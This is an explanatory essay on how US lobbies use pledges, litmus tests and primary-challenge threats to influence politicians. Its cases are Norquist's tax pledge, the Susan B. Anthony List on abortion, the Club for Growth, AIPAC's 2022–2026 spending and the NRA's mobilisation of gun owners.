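Gale and Kelly pointed out that the federal pledge does not cover payroll taxes, or new taxes on energy, consumption or wealth. It also does not cover tariffs, which President Trump raised sharply in 2025. The stricter version for state politicians commits them to oppose every tax increase.

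Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that penalizes someone for changing their mind later. A candidate can gain from one because voters have good reason to doubt ordinary campaign promises. Norquist's pledge is politically risky to break because it is short enough to quote in an advertisement, witnesses sign the form, and his group publishes the signers' names. It has no exceptions for wars or disasters, so a signer cannot plead special circumstances. A single recorded vote can break it, and anyone can look up that vote. A rival nearly always stands to gain by pointing out the breach, perhaps a primary challenger with money from the Club for Growth, a conservative donors' group.

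The promise also lasts as long as the signer holds the same office. Robert Andrews, a New Jersey Democrat, signed in 1992 thinking it covered one term. Twenty years later he was still on the group's list, according to PBS NewsHour's *Norquist Anti-Tax Pledge Plays Starring Role in Fiscal Debate* (2012). His office said he now thought such a pledge was the wrong policy, but he had never broken it.

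Refusing to sign can hurt a Republican too. Bob Dole declined to sign a no-new-taxes pledge during a televised debate in February 1988. Two days later he lost the New Hampshire primary to George H. W. Bush, though Bush also had the state's governor campaigning for him. In the 2012 contest, every Republican presidential candidate except Jon Huntsman signed.

### How the pledge held up

Bush had signed the pledge, according to National Security Journal's *Would Trump Try to Raise Taxes on the Rich?*, and had promised "no new taxes" at the 1988 Republican convention. In 1990 he agreed with Democrats in Congress to raise the top income tax rate from 28% to 31%. Pat Buchanan attacked him for it in the 1992 primaries and won 37% of the vote in New Hampshire. Bush lost reelection that November.

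Norquist still cites this as a warning, but Gale and Kelly doubted that the tax increase cost Bush the election. His approval fell around the time of the deal, but rose to about 90% in March 1991, after the Gulf War, then sank to 35% by July 1992. The weak economy seems to explain that collapse better than the tax increase does, since the collapse began months after voters had apparently forgiven it. But Buchanan's vote suggests that the broken promise hurt Bush within his own party. No Republican in either chamber voted for the 1993 budget, which raised the top rate again, although they had plenty of other reasons to oppose a Democratic president's plan.

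The table shows how many members of Congress had signed at different times. The 2004 figures come from Gale and Kelly, those for 2011 to 2013 from PBS NewsHour, and the rest from Norquist's group.

| Date | House signers | Senate signers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 election | 209 | 40 |
| June 2004 | 216 | 42 |
| 2010 | 172 | 34 |
| 2011–12 | 238 | 41 |
| January 2013 | 219 | 39 |
| Campaign for the 2026 elections | 192 | 42 |

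These totals mostly follow the number of Republicans in Congress. About 90% of them had signed in 2004, compared with 88% in the Americans for Tax Reform count from the 2026 campaign. Four House Democrats were signers in 2004, and none are now. The House total must fall again in January 2027, because Democrats have just won their largest majority there in 34 years (Bowdey, 2026, *If Republicans Want to Win in 2028, They Need to Motivate Pro-Life*). But candidates still sign, including Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, who did so in September 2026 (Urban Milwaukee, *Tom Tiffany Signs Taxpayer Protection Pledge to Oppose New Tax Hikes*).

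The pledge faced its hardest test between 2011 and 2013, when Republicans controlled the House under a Democratic president. *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee* (Thurber, 2012) describes how Congress raised the federal debt limit in August 2011, cut spending and set up a joint committee to reduce the deficit further. Republicans on the committee offered $300 billion in extra revenue along with a lower top tax rate, according to The Week's *No deal on deficit reduction*. Democrats wanted at least $1 trillion in new taxes before making major cuts to benefit programmes. John Kerry, a Democrat on the committee, called Norquist its 13th member, while the Republican Jon Kyl blamed Democrats for protecting Medicare and Social Security. The talks failed, which triggered automatic spending cuts.

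The Republican offer would apparently have broken the pledge, since it raised revenue overall. So the pledge probably limited how much Republicans would concede, but it didn't rule out every concession.

At the end of 2012, George W. Bush's tax cuts were about to expire just as the automatic spending cuts began. Michigan Public (2012) reported that Lindsey Graham, Saxby Chambliss and a few other congressional Republicans said they would no longer abide by the pledge. The Republican speaker, John Boehner, then proposed letting rates rise only for millionaires. Norquist said this would not break the pledge, because the rates were going up anyway, according to The Washington Times (2012). The Washington Times (2013) reported that he took the same view of the final deal in January 2013, which let rates rise on incomes above $400,000.

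In 2004 Gale and Kelly had interpreted the pledge as forbidding signers to let a temporary tax cut expire. Norquist's more lenient reading may have protected the pledge, because a mass breach that voters ignored would have shown politicians that they could safely break it. Even with his permission, 64% of House Republicans voted against the deal, according to WHYY's *Cliff notes*.

In May 2025 Trump considered raising the top rate on incomes above $2.5 million from 37% to 39.6%. Norquist told him it would be "political death", according to The Hill's *Trump millionaire tax hike idea upends Republican political wisdom*. Other Republicans objected that it would hurt small businesses. But Chip Roy, one of the strictest budget-cutters in the House, thought it worth considering. The Daily Beast reported that the House bill kept the rate at 37%.

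### How voters treat a broken promise

Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested the pledge in *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments* (2012), with survey experiments during the 2011 debt crisis. They asked people to choose between anonymous senators, one of whom had signed the pledge and then broken it. The pledge-breaker had a good excuse, since the new taxes came with spending cuts and went towards reducing the deficit. Even people who wanted this mix called the senator dishonest and immoral, according to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012). If a Republican signer faced a Democrat who had not signed, breaking the pledge would hurt the Republican unless about 98% of voters wanted higher taxes.

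A simplified example shows how large the penalty for breaking a pledge must be to produce such a figure. Suppose that voting for a tax increase gains a senator ten points among voters who want it and loses her ten among those who don't. Without a pledge, she benefits if more than half of voters want the increase. If she also loses five points with everyone for breaking a pledge, more than three-quarters must want it. The threshold reaches 98% only if she loses 9.6 points, so on these assumptions voters would have to care almost as much about the broken pledge as about the tax.

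Real voters know more about their senators than whether they kept a pledge. The American Prospect (2012) reported the journalist Ezra Klein's objection that a popular incumbent such as Tom Coburn of Oklahoma might survive breaking the pledge. Klein also asked whether Republicans could protect one another by all breaking it together. The magazine replied that each of them would still prefer the deal to pass without his or her own vote, to avoid a primary challenge, so the deal might never pass.

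Other research on broken promises is mixed. In two experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 people, *Asymmetric Accountability* found that broken pledges often affected people's view of a government more than kept ones. Keeping a pledge could even lower a government's support, because it annoyed opponents more than it pleased supporters. But according to *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges*, earlier studies found that voters punished broken pledges in laboratory experiments but not in real elections. Voters may also disagree about what counts as a pledge, although a signed form leaves less room for doubt. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (Krishnarajan and Jensen, 2021) investigated what voters consider a pledge by varying who made a statement and how firmly they worded it.

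But even a clear promise doesn't always bind a politician. Many candidates in the 1980s and 1990s promised to serve only a few terms, and most of those who won stayed on with little trouble, according to WNYC's *The Proliferation (And Problem) with Pledges*. George Nethercutt, who defeated Speaker Foley in 1994 partly over term limits, promised to leave after three terms but ran for a fourth in 2000 and won. Voters who like their representative and benefit from his seniority have a reason to forgive him for staying.

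The evidence from legislators' votes is weaker, because politicians who dislike taxes are more likely to sign. Gale and Kelly found that at least 98% of the signers who voted had supported each of the tax cuts of 2001, 2002 and 2003. But nearly all the signers were Republicans, and the pledge did not require them to cut taxes. In Virginia, 32 Republican legislators helped pass a $1.38 billion tax plan in 2004, and The Washington Times (2004) reported that only four of them had broken a pledge. The other 28 may have declined to sign because they were willing to raise taxes.

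In April 2012 the Senate voted on a minimum tax rate of 30% for millionaires, which about seven in ten Americans supported. Of the 47 Republican senators, 41 had signed the pledge and six had not. Susan Collins, who had refused to sign, was the only Republican to vote for the tax. Tomz and Van Houweling argued that the pledge discourages even non-signers from raising taxes. This vote is consistent with their argument, but party loyalty would explain it equally well.

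### A litmus test on abortion

The Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and for years afterwards both parties in Congress were divided over it. EMILY's List, a PAC that supports Democratic women who favour abortion rights, did very well in the 1992 elections. Rachel MacNair, a Quaker peace activist, responded by founding the Susan B. Anthony List to help women of either party who opposed abortion. Later in the 1990s the group began to endorse men as well, at first mainly those running against women who supported abortion rights. By then a candidate's position on abortion mattered more to the group than electing women. Marjorie Dannenfelser joined early on and became its long-serving leader.

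In November 2009, 64 House Democrats voted for an amendment by Bart Stupak of Michigan to keep federal money in President Obama's health bill from paying for insurance that covered abortion. The Senate's version had weaker restrictions, but in March 2010 Stupak and several allies agreed to vote for it after Obama promised an executive order restricting the use of federal money for abortion. The bill passed by 219 votes to 212 and would have failed if four Democrats had switched to no.

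The Susan B. Anthony List had planned to give Stupak an award that same week. It withdrew the award and campaigned against Democrats who had made the same choice. One was Steve Driehaus of Ohio, whom it accused of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus said this was false and complained to the state elections commission, starting a legal dispute that reached the Supreme Court. He lost his seat in November 2010, but the campaign may not have decided his race, since many Democrats who had voted against the health law also lost in what was a very good year for Republicans.

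The break with these Democrats did the group little harm at first, because most of their replacements were Republicans who already agreed with it. Democratic activists had a litmus test too. Dan Lipinski of Illinois, an anti-abortion Democrat who had opposed the final health bill, lost a 2020 primary to a challenger backed by abortion-rights groups, even though the Susan B. Anthony List had canvassed for him. In September 2021, only one House Democrat, Henry Cuellar of Texas, voted against a bill to protect abortion rights in federal law. That vote is not directly comparable with the 2009 vote, since some people support a right to abortion but not public funding for it. Still, the party's anti-abortion wing had clearly almost disappeared. Republicans who supported abortion rights had become nearly as rare in the House.

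In 2011 the group asked Republican presidential candidates to promise to appoint judges who would apply the Constitution's original meaning, choose opponents of abortion for relevant government posts, end public funding of abortion and of organisations that performed it, and sign a ban on abortion later in pregnancy. Mitt Romney refused, saying the funding promise could hurt hospitals. He won the nomination, and the group supported him against Obama anyway.

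Donald Trump needed the group more than Romney had. He had called himself "very pro-choice" in 1999, and in January 2016 Dannenfelser and other activists urged Iowa's Republicans to support anyone but him. That September, Trump promised in a letter to appoint anti-abortion justices, sign a ban on abortion after 20 weeks, stop funding Planned Parenthood as long as it performed abortions, and make the existing limits on federal funding of abortion permanent. Dannenfelser agreed to lead his coalition of abortion opponents. Trump had published a list of possible Supreme Court nominees, so voters could check whether he kept the first promise.

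Trump appointed three justices, and all three voted to overturn *Roe* in June 2022. The other promises depended on Congress. A 20-week ban got 51 votes in the Senate in 2018, nine short of the 60 it needed. Congress did not stop Medicaid payments to Planned Parenthood until 2025, and then only for a year.

The political scientist Paul Frymer calls a group of voters "captured" when one party can take them for granted because the other will not compete for them. Abortion opponents were largely captured by 2016, but that was when they achieved the most. They needed a president to nominate judges and a Senate majority to confirm the nominees, and helping one party win was an effective way to get both. Capture became a bigger problem when they wanted Republicans to take positions that could lose elections.

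### After *Roe*

Ending the constitutional right to abortion let states ban it and let voters decide the question directly. In August 2022, 59% of voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion from the state constitution. Abortion-rights measures won in seven of the ten states that voted on them in 2024. Bans in some states also did not reduce the national number of abortions, partly because doctors elsewhere could mail pills to patients. Anti-abortion groups therefore wanted national restrictions.

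SBA Pro-Life America, formerly the Susan B. Anthony List, said in 2023 that it would oppose any presidential candidate who did not support a national abortion limit of 15 weeks or stricter. In April 2024, Trump said that states should decide. The group said it was deeply disappointed but still worked to elect him because it considered the Democratic candidate worse. The threat failed because Trump could see that the group had no acceptable alternative.

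By July 2026, many leaders of the pro-life movement thought it was in serious trouble, according to *The pro-life movement is in jeopardy. Can it pull through?* (Korkus, 2026). That autumn, some Republican candidates for governor retreated from their earlier positions on abortion, according to *The Republican governor candidates walking back some of their abortion stances* (PBS News, 2026).

The group spent $80 million on the 2026 elections and reached more than 10 million voters, or about $8 each, according to McKinnon's *Democrats' Agenda of Abortions Up to Birth is Motivating Pro-Life Voters* (2026). LifeNews' *Pro-Life Group Launches Massive Campaign to Defeat Pro-Abortion Democrats* (2026) described its use of canvassers, post, digital advertising and early-voting drives. SBA Pro-Life America's *$8M Campaign Slams Democrats in Key Races on Extreme Abortion Agenda* (2026) announced a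 late effort against Democrats including Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The number of people contacted does not measure how many changed their vote or turned out as a result.

Just before the election, Hawkins (2026), in *Don’t blame the pro-life movement for Republican losses*, warned that abortion opponents might stay at home if Republicans kept failing them. Staying at home is the main threat available to voters who will never support the other party, though it is weaker than a threat to switch. Republicans then lost heavily. Bowdey concluded that the party must do more to motivate Christian abortion opponents before 2028. Ross (2026), in *Pro-lifers should change their tone, not their truth*, wanted the movement to keep its beliefs but express them differently.

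Many leading Republican contenders for 2028 will not endorse major abortion restrictions because a national ban is so unpopular, according to *Major right-wing group blasts GOP over 'hundreds of thousands of dead babies'* (Luthra and Panetta, 2026). The article also reports that the election increased the number of Democrats who call themselves personally "pro-life". Some of these Democrats may still support legal abortion, so the anti-abortion movement cannot count on their votes. But if a few would vote for restrictions, the movement's supporters would again have a reason to consider both parties.

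### Do pledges prevent compromise?

Critics of the tax pledge say it makes bargaining impossible. Brookings' *The only tax pledge worth making* (2025) asked why Democrats should negotiate over spending if Republicans refuse to consider taxes. Ted Yoho, a Florida Republican who won a House seat in 2012 without signing, worried that the pledge would stop him from paying for a major war.

Democrats have made narrower promises. Barack Obama ruled out tax increases for households earning less than $250,000, and Joe Biden raised the threshold to $400,000. Brookings cited an estimate that raising all income tax rates by a tenth would bring in over $200 billion a year. Exempting income below $400,000 would cut that revenue by two-thirds, partly because richer households would also avoid the increase on their first $400,000.

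Norquist replied in 2012 that Congress never restrains spending once tax increases are being considered. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining partly supports him, because a negotiator who visibly cannot give way may force the other side to concede. In 2011 Republicans won spending cuts without a tax increase. But refusing to give way fails if the other side is equally committed, and Democrats on the joint committee would not cut benefits without new taxes.

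Gale and Kelly tested the broader claim that lower taxes eventually force the government to spend less. They adjusted the figures for the business cycle and expressed them as shares of national income.

| Period | Change in federal revenue | Change in federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1992 | −2.0 points | +0.6 points |
| 1992–2000 | +1.8 points | −2.4 points |
| 2000–2004 | −3.5 points | +1.4 points |

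Spending rose when revenue fell and fell when revenue rose, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Three periods are too few to prove much, and the end of the Cold War helped reduce spending in the 1990s. But the pledge's signers were not strict about spending. In 2003, 86% of the signers who voted supported a new Medicare drug benefit, then the largest expansion of a benefit programme in decades. The Tax Foundation suggested that a pledge against new spending would make more sense, because a promise not to raise taxes can encourage borrowing.

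Stupak's case raises the same difficulty. The concession he obtained was an executive order, which a later president could revoke, so abortion opponents had a reasonable objection to the deal. A litmus test can still allow gradual change. The Susan B. Anthony List supported bans that would have left most abortions legal, but it would not accept a vote for a law that, in its view, paid for abortion.

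Tomz and Van Houweling had a different worry, that pledges stop politicians from responding when public opinion changes. Americans for Tax Reform answers that signers make their promise to voters, who can choose whether to enforce it. That is a good defence of a politician who keeps a promise from the last election, but it is less convincing for Andrews, some of whose voters in 2012 were children when he signed.

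## When does the threat of a primary defeat work?

Politicians who break the tax pledge mostly fear a primary challenger, and many other lobbies rely on the same fear. But a lobby can afford only a few serious challenges in any election. To influence Congress, it needs the members it leaves alone to change their votes because of what happened to the ones it attacked.

### How two defeats can move 60 votes

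A legislator thinking of voting against a lobby has to estimate how likely the lobby is to back a challenger against her and how likely that challenger is to win. If the vote brings a 5% chance of a challenge, and the challenger would have a 20% chance of winning, the vote gives her a 1% chance of losing her seat. She should cast it only if it matters more to her than avoiding that risk, perhaps because other voters want it or she believes in it.

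Suppose 200 members of a party all want to vote against a lobby. Some would accept almost no risk of losing their seat to do so, the most committed would accept a 4% risk, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The lobby can fund four challenges and chooses its targets at random from those who defy it. If members think a challenger has an 18% chance of winning, 20 of them will yield. The other 180 each have a 4-in-180 chance of being challenged, and so a 0.4% chance of losing their seat, which they are willing to accept.

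Suppose two of the four challengers win, and members raise their estimate of a challenger's chances to 48%. The two defeats increase the number of members who yield by 60, to 80, with no increase in the lobby's budget.

| Members' estimate of a challenger's chance of winning | Members who yield | Members who defy | Chance that a defiant member loses the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20 | 180 | 0.4% |
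| 32% | 40 | 160 | 0.8% |
| 42% | 60 | 140 | 1.2% |
| 48% | 80 | 120 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Above 50% | 200 | 0 | none left to challenge |

The effect is this large because each member who yields leaves fewer targets for the same four challengers, which raises the risk for everyone else. Above 50%, members keep yielding until all of them have yielded. But the process also works in reverse, so a few failed challenges can lead many members to stop yielding at once. The threat would also weaken if a shift in public opinion doubled the vote's value to every member. Only about 28 would then yield at the 48% estimate, rather than 80.

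Real lobbies prefer to target incumbents who are already weak, so a popular member has less to fear than the example suggests.

Threats can also explain why lobbies seem to gain far more from policy than they spend on contributions. American sugar producers gained more than $1 billion from government protection in 1998, while their PACs gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that politicians also respond to money a group might give to their opponents. In their model, a group that gives a candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 gets as much support from her as if it had given her $12,000 and made no threat.

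Chamon and Kaplan's model fits some odd patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties rarely funded both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. Chamon and Kaplan did not model primaries, and they studied groups that do not mind who wins as long as the winner supports their policy. Still, they found that limits on contributions weaken threats, which suggests that super PACs should have strengthened them.

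### The Club for Growth

The Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, has backed challengers to moderate Republicans since 2000. *Getting Primaried* (Boatright 2009) quotes the Club's founder, Stephen Moore, boasting that incumbents "start wetting their pants" when the Club threatens them. Moore's main target in 2004 was Arlen Specter, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Specter beat the Club's candidate, Pat Toomey, by about 17,000 votes out of just over a million.

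In 2009, facing a rematch with Toomey, Specter joined the Democrats. His switch helped give them the 60 Senate votes they needed to pass the health reform that the Club opposed. A primary threat can therefore backfire if its target is able to switch parties. The Club still got the senator it wanted, because Specter lost the Democratic primary in 2010 and Toomey won the seat that November.

The Club for Growth first unseated an incumbent in 2006, when Joe Schwarz of Michigan lost his primary after a single term. In 2008 it spent about $600,000 in Maryland against Wayne Gilchrest, a long-serving moderate, who got 33% of the primary vote to Andy Harris's 43%. Harris then narrowly lost the general election to a Democrat. In 2012 the Club helped defeat Senator Richard Lugar in Indiana's primary, and Republicans lost that seat too. Such losses hurt the party, but the Club may gain if they make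 the remaining Republicans fear a primary challenge.

Members can avoid punishment only if they know what provokes it. The Club publishes an annual scorecard of votes on economic policy, and by 2009 it was also circulating lists of the Republicans who had voted for the most spending. Its choice of targets was fairly predictable too. Boatright compared the voting records of House Republicans who faced ideological challenges between 2002 and 2008 with how their districts voted for president. The Club had targeted Schwarz, Gilchrest and Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who were all clearly more liberal than their districts, and had left alone five others who were not.

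Very few incumbents face a challenge of this kind. House members sought re-election 7,828 times between 1970 and 2008, and they got less than 75% of the primary vote in only 9.2% of those cases. Few of these cases involved challengers from the party's ideological wing, who affected 1.4% of Republican incumbents and 0.8% of Democrats. Boatright found no reason for about 30% of the serious challenges, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Scandal and doubts about competence were more dangerous than ideology, and accounted for half the cases in which an incumbent failed to win a majority.

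Primary challenges have since become more common. *Do Primary Elections Promote Extremism in U.S. Politics?* (Scholars Strategy Network, 2014), a brief by Boatright with an update on the 2024 election, reports that the average number of House incumbents held to 75% or less of the primary vote rose from 26 in the 2000s to 67 in the 2010s and 2020s. Republicans accounted for the whole increase. Successful challenges did not become more common, so a typical challenger's chance of winning must have fallen, and an incumbent's overall risk may not have changed much.

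Members of Congress may behave as if a primary defeat were more likely than it is. Barton (2022), in *Congress is polarized. Fear of being ‘primaried’ is one reason*, sees growing challenges from the extremes as a cause of gridlock. R Street Institute's *Anticipating Trouble* argues that incumbents often overstate the danger and adjust their behaviour in advance. If so, counting defeats understates the threat's influence.

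Boatright thought the threat of a primary could change how incumbents behave, but found only anecdotes to support this. In 2009, for example, there was talk of a primary challenge to Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa while he was negotiating with Democrats over health reform, and some commentators blamed that talk for his reluctance to compromise. But Grassley may have disliked the bill anyway. Groups also have a reason to exaggerate the threat, since a challenge attracts donors and publicity even if it fails. Boatright told Good Authority, a political science site, that groups usually concentrate on one or two primaries, often in small states or states with unusual rules such as Utah, to show that they can beat an incumbent.

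### AIPAC starts spending

The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), founded in the early 1950s, lobbies for close relations between the United States and Israel. For decades it had no political action committee (PAC) and endorsed no candidates. It vetted candidates, often asking them for a position paper on Israel, and its members could then decide whom to support with their own money. Washington Examiner's *How AIPAC’s spending strategy evolved* (2026) describes AIPAC as coordinating donors and allied organisations behind the scenes. This approach suited AIPAC because it wanted support from both parties, and both largely agreed with it at the time.

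In December 2021 AIPAC set up a PAC and a super PAC, the United Democracy Project (UDP). According to Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026), AIPAC's chief executive, Howard Kohr, cited growing partisanship, a vocal minority hostile to Israel and the rising cost of campaigns as reasons. He said AIPAC wanted to defend its friends and "send a message to detractors". In 2022 AIPAC backed 365 candidates from both parties with more than $17 million in direct support.

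The threat was clearest in 2024, when two of Israel's strongest critics in the House lost Democratic primaries. UDP spent $14.5 million to unseat Jamaal Bowman of New York, more than half of the $25.2 million spent on advertising in the race, according to Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026). In Missouri, UDP spent $5.2 million against Cori Bush and $3.4 million for her challenger, Wesley Bell.

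UDP's advertisements seldom mentioned Israel. They attacked Bowman and Bush for voting against President Biden's infrastructure law, which most Democratic voters liked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found pro-Israel groups using the same approach in several later races. A lobby can help defeat a candidate even when voters don't share its priorities, if it can find another reason for them to reject that candidate.

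Both incumbents had other problems. Bowman had pleaded guilty to setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, and his opponent, George Latimer, ran the county that contained most of the district. Federal investigators were looking into the Bush campaign's security payments. UDP probably chose targets it thought it could beat, since it stayed out of that year's primaries against Summer Lee and Ilhan Omar, who were also prominent critics of Israel.

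The money is more likely to have decided Bush's race than Bowman's. She lost by less than six points, so she would have survived if about 3% of the voters had switched from Bell to her. Bowman lost by about 17 points and needed more than 8% to switch. But deterrence depended on what other members believed, and many people credited AIPAC with both defeats. The defeats also stood out because only four House incumbents lost primaries that year.

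### The defeat of Thomas Massie

AIPAC's most prominent Republican target was Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who wanted to end military aid to Israel. He lost his May 2026 primary by ten points to Ed Gallrein, who held the seat for the Republicans in November (Schramm, *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Democrat Melissa Strange for US House seat*, 2026). The two sides spent $37 million, a record for a House primary. UDP contributed $4.1 million, mostly to attack Massie, and the Republican Jewish Coalition's super PAC spent $3.9 million (WKYU, *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race*, 2026).

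President Trump may have mattered more. He had endorsed Gallrein and was angry with Massie for opposing military strikes on Iran and for forcing the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A super PAC run by Trump's campaign advisers spent $7.4 million, nearly as much as the two pro-Israel groups combined. Some of its largest donors also supported Israel, so the two campaigns are hard to separate.

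Massie's campaign and its allies spent more than $18 million, only slightly less than the other side. Without the $8 million from the pro-Israel groups, he would have had a large spending advantage. The groups may have kept him from drowning out Trump's message, but the result is weak evidence that they could have beaten him without Trump.

### When the money becomes the issue

AIPAC's support was becoming a liability in Democratic primaries because the wars in Gaza and Iran had badly damaged Israel's reputation with the party's voters. In August 2025, three House Democrats who had benefited from AIPAC's support said they would no longer take its money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gaza conflict drives some AIPAC-backed Democrats to reject 2026 cash*. One was Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom UDP had helped with about $2 million in 2022. Several possible presidential candidates,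 including Senators Cory Booker and Ruben Gallego, also promised to refuse AIPAC's money.

A candidate who refuses AIPAC's contributions gives up little, since its PAC could give only about $10,000 per election cycle and UDP could still spend on the candidate's behalf. Lara Friedman, who runs the Foundation for Middle East Peace, told The Intercept (2025) that swearing off the money meant nothing on its own and that candidates' positions would matter more.

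UDP spent heavily in 2026, but some of its campaigns backfired badly. In a special primary for a safe Democratic seat in New Jersey, it attacked Tom Malinowski, a pro-Israel former congressman who was open to limits on military aid. Malinowski lost to Analilia Mejia, a much harsher critic of Israel's government. In a crowded race, unlike a two-candidate one, nobody can be sure who will benefit from an attack on one candidate, and in New Jersey the attacks apparently helped the candidate AIPAC should have feared most. The attacks also showed moderate Democrats that supporting Israel on most questions might not protect them, which gave them less reason to try to satisfy AIPAC.

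UDP also hid some of its spending. In February it sent $5.3 million to two new committees, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, for four primaries in Illinois. Its side won two of them. By the end of May, UDP and another pro-Israel group had routed almost $8 million of their $30.66 million in election spending through nine other committees, according to *The Pro-Israel Super PAC Cinematic Universe* (Dayen, 2026). Most of these transfers became public only after people had voted.

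Hiding who funds a campaign may help win a race, but it weakens deterrence. AIPAC wants politicians to know that it punishes its critics, while the candidates it supports may do better if voters don't know who is paying. Later disclosure can partly solve this problem, because other politicians will still learn who paid for the attacks. But activists and reporters will learn it too, and the hidden spending can then become a grievance in later races.

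The largest failure was in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate in August. *Israel skeptics flood Congress in stinging defeat for AIPAC* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that UDP spent about $30.6 million on the race, with $20.1 million used to attack Abdul El-Sayed and $10.5 million to support Haley Stevens, a more moderate member of the House. El-Sayed criticised Stevens for having AIPAC's support, won the nomination, and beat the Republican Mike Rogers in November.

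Even Rogers, who strongly supports Israel, did not want AIPAC's name attached to his campaign. Axios' *Mike Rogers-AIPAC rupture roils Michigan Senate race* (2026) reported that his allies suggested AIPAC send its donors to a pro-Rogers super PAC instead of running its own advertisements. AIPAC wanted to be seen helping defeat El-Sayed and argued that he would link Rogers to the group anyway.

UDP's spokesman, Patrick Dorton, complained that left-wing candidates attacked only AIPAC, although committees funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent comparable sums. The Democratic commentator Van Jones thought it fair to criticise AIPAC but warned against treating it as a front for a foreign government, an idea that is false and echoes an old slur about the loyalty of American Jews.

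On 21 October AIPAC announced that it would stop endorsing candidates, making PAC contributions and passing on donations earmarked for particular candidates. *AIPAC changes political strategy after election losses, ends direct donations to candidates* (Edelson, 2026) quotes a letter in which AIPAC's leaders said the change would let them expand giving by individuals. Those donations would no longer carry AIPAC's name in candidates' financial reports. AIPAC thus gave up the part of its operation that most embarrassed its allies, but UDP, the part that most threatened its opponents, would continue as before.

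### Did AIPAC lose in 2026?

The answer depends on whether one counts money or candidates. Measured by money, 2026 went very badly for AIPAC. The table takes its spending figures for 2022 and 2024 from Michigan Public and the rest from Responsible Statecraft's *AIPAC dumped more than $55 million into losing midterm races* (2026). The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, is critical of American policy towards Israel.

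| Election | Spending | Share that went to races AIPAC's side won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26 million | 69% |
| 2024 | $37.9 million | 87% |
| 2026 | $84.1 million, including allied committees | 34% |

Michigan accounts for much of the fall. UDP spent $31.5 million there across the primary and general elections, more than half of all the money that went to losing races in 2026. Without Michigan, about 55% of the spending went to races that AIPAC's side won, which is still a lower share than in 2022 or 2024, but not drastically lower.

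AIPAC and UDP spent money on 333 of the 473 seats up for election, and their candidates won far more often than they lost, according to Lacy (2026), in *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress*. AIPAC celebrated 234 wins, according to Middle East Monitor's *‘America is not lost’* (2026). But many of the winners would have been safe without AIPAC's help, and such wins inflate its record, as they do those of the NRA and LCV. Dany Bahar, an economist at Brown University, told Michigan Public that AIPAC's win rate was about average for a single-issue group, though it spent far more than most.

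Members' votes are a better test of deterrence. In July 2026, two months after losing his primary, Massie proposed an amendment to remove $3 billion in aid to Israel. It failed, but 103 Democrats voted for it. AIPAC removed the donation buttons for more than a dozen of them from its website, according to the Washington Examiner's *AIPAC cuts funding to Democrats who voted to end Israel aid*. Democrats who supported the amendment had received about $11 million through AIPAC over the years.

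Democrats now had more to gain from defying AIPAC because their voters wanted them to, and El-Sayed soon showed that a candidate could survive the attacks. Republican voters had changed much less. About 70% still sympathised more with Israelis than with Palestinians, according to NPR's *Israel is a key issue in Democratic primaries* (2026). Most Republicans in Congress therefore had little reason to defy AIPAC, so we can't tell from their votes whether they were afraid of it.

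## Does the power come from voters or from donors?

AIPAC's super PAC helped defeat two members of Congress with advertisements that hardly mentioned Israel, so it did not need many voters who cared about Israel. The NRA relied on gun owners who would read its grades for candidates and vote based on them. If a lobby's power comes from donors, a few rich people can substitute for a movement, but if it comes from committed voters, a group without them can buy little lasting influence.

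### How gun owners became a bloc

Owning a gun doesn't automatically make someone part of a political group. Political scientist Matthew Lacombe thinks the NRA deliberately cultivated gun owners' shared identity. For his book *Firepower*, he examined 872 editorials from American Rifleman, the NRA's main magazine. He used a computer model to sort the text by topic and kept the 422 that were at least two-thirds about gun control. He also studied more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers, including The New York Times and the Arizona Republic, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*. Both collections run from 1930 to 2008.

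Lacombe's *Coding Rules and Examples* counts a text as using identity language if it praises gun owners or disparages supporters of gun control. A text frames a law in identity terms if it discusses what the law would do to gun owners' lives or values. That would include an argument that gun control leaves families unable to defend themselves, but not an argument that a law won't reduce crime. A research assistant independently classified 356 of the documents and agreed with Lacombe 86% of the time.

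About 80% of the editorials promoted a gun-owner identity. They called gun owners law-abiding, peaceable and patriotic, and their opponents fanatical or Communist. Most of the flattering words have no inherent connection to guns, as the Gun Culture 2.0 blog post *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association* (2020) points out. These words appeared in the editorials before gun owners used them in letters. Lacombe's own summary, *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017), reports that nearly two-thirds of pro-gun letters used identity language, and that their themes changed along with those of the editorials. Far fewer than half of the letters supporting gun control used such language, and those that did were usually attacking the NRA.

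The NRA also used this identity to get people to act. Lacombe's estimates imply that an editorial that discussed policy and used identity language had about a 13% chance of including a call to action if it described no threat to gun owners, and about a 51% chance if it did. NRA members responded, and their letters and calls to Congress far outnumbered those from gun control supporters in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013.

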